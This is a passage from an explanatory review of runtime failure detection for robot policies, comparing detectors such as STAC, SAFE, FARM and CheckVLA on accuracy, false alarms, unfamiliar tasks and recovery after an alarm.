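These steady errors are the robot equivalent of a confident failure. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones, after an average of 9.6 seconds. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, by the formula above.

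Sentinel's tests also show why an unfamiliar scene should not by itself count as a failure. In one test, two robots had to close a box whose size had been changed, and they still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how unusual the images were raised an alarm in every successful run. The best version of STAC raised an alarm in 7% of the successful runs and detected 99% of the failures.

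*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* tested a family of detectors, called FAIL-Detect, that learn only from successful runs. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. When the best detector was picked for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures overstate the accuracy a user should expect, because a user has to choose one detector in advance.

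In simulation, the detectors' thresholds set under normal conditions still worked after the researchers moved the camera by 10 cm during a run. On real robots, thresholds set under normal conditions often failed when conditions changed. When the towel to be folded started out crumpled, or the cleaning towel was a new colour, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but someone first has to notice the change and collect those runs.

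### Detectors on unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* (2025) learns from failures as well as successes. It computes a failure score from the policy's internal features. The researchers tested it on tasks left out of its training and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. Over four simulated tests, one version of SAFE averaged 78% on these tasks, compared with 54% to 62% for scores based on the probabilities of the policy's outputs.

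A later comparison was less favourable. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect failure from a world model's internal features, and retested SAFE and other detectors on the same runs. They compared all runs of a task over the same number of steps, so that no detector could infer failure from a run's length.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Three unfamiliar tasks |
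|---|---|---|
| FARM | 84% | 65% |
| SAFE | 78% | 57% |
| STAC, single-plan version | 61% | 67% |

The two trained detectors each scored about 20 points lower on the unfamiliar tasks, while STAC, which learns nothing about particular tasks, scored slightly higher. Three tasks are too few to rank the methods firmly, but the trained detectors' drop resembles the failures they are meant to catch. Without retraining, FARM also scored 52%, close to chance, on 778 runs of a different real robot. Training on labelled runs from that robot raised the score to 76%, so the features contained useful information that the original detector had not learned to use.

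World models offer another signal of failure, prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and the observed scene. In the cable-handling test by Ward and colleagues, prediction error detected 87.5% of failures with 11.7% false alarms. It missed slightly more failures than the same model's uncertainty did. The researchers suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by luck even when the situation is unfamiliar. But the test had so few failed runs that the gap amounts to less than one failure.

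In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested prediction error on a larger scale, in simulated kitchens. Their robot carries out a sequence of actions without looking again until the sequence ends. A separate world model predicts what the cameras should show if the actions are working, and a small network checks for persistent differences between the predicted and actual views. The monitor restarts the prediction from each new observation. With false alarms held to about 5% of successful runs, it detected 77.9% of failures early enough to recover. That figure fell to 62.8% without the restarts and to 48.6% when the world model did not receive the robot's actions. The second drop suggests that changes in the scene are hard to interpret without information about what the robot was meant to do.

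In the test, 74% of all failures occurred in runs where the policy showed little uncertainty before it started to act. The world-model check rated about two-thirds of those failures as high-risk, so prediction error detected many failures that the policy's own uncertainty missed.

### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can still act on it. In an illustrative timeline for CheckVLA, an object slips in the gripper at 1.5 seconds, the alarm comes at 2.0 seconds, and the robot switches to a new plan at 2.3 seconds. Without the alarm, the robot would continue as if its grip were secure until 5.0 seconds.

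The same study gives the best evidence that reacting to alarms helps. A robot that replanned at regular intervals completed 27.6% of its tasks. When it replanned in response to alarms instead, making almost the same number of new plans, it completed 31.5%. The full system reached 36.1%, but part of that gain came from a memory of earlier steps and a better way of revising plans. Interventions can do harm, too. After deliberate disturbances, the full method saved 16.9% of runs that would otherwise have failed and caused failure in 2.8% that would have succeeded. Waiting for the planned sequence to end saved 7.4% and caused failure in 4.8%.

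There is less evidence from real robots. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had two robot arms pack reels 40 times. Their monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and prepared recovery routines fixed 13 of those. The arms completed 35 runs, and the monitor never started a recovery unnecessarily. The researchers did not test the arms without the monitor, so the experiment does not measure how many runs the monitor saved.

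A system can also use the error to correct its model. In the falling-ball example, a gap of 7.6 cm after 0.2 seconds means the model's gravity is too low by 2 × 0.076 / 0.2² = 3.8 m/s². Adding this to the model's value gives the true value of 9.8 m/s². A tracking error of 1 cm would change the estimate by 0.5 m/s². The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a related method that feeds each observed state back into the world model before the robot relies on its next prediction.

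The other possible responses suit different causes. Stopping is safe if the arm has not yet touched the tower, but not if it is holding the tower up. Slowing down gives the monitor more observations per centimetre of the robot's movement, but does not slow a falling object. A second camera angle can correct a misread offset, but not a model's failure to account for counterweights.

Handing over to a person takes time, and people also make errors, such as expecting a precarious but stable tower to fall. For a tower with known dimensions, a simulator would be a better fallback. The robot studies here tested detection or automatic recovery, not handover, so they don't show how often a person would improve the result.

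### Late warnings and unseen outcomes

Prediction error appears only after something has started to go wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure from that prediction, which can give a warning before the robot moves. However, the warning depends on another learned forecast. If that forecast contains the same physical mistake as the plan, the action will look safe.

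A robot can also fail at a task when its model predicts correctly. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) points out that a model can accurately predict the result of an action that ends in a missed grasp. A monitor that only compares predicted and actual results would not detect this failure, so it also has to check whether the predicted result is the one the task requires.

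Some outcomes are never observed. Suppose builders use a tower judge to decide which stacks to leave standing. If it wrongly approves a stack, the stack falls and reveals the error, but the builders take down every stack it rejects and never learn which ones would have stood. Their records would then show only wrong approvals, however long they kept them. To find wrong rejections, they would have to test a random sample of rejected stacks in a simulator or behind a barrier.
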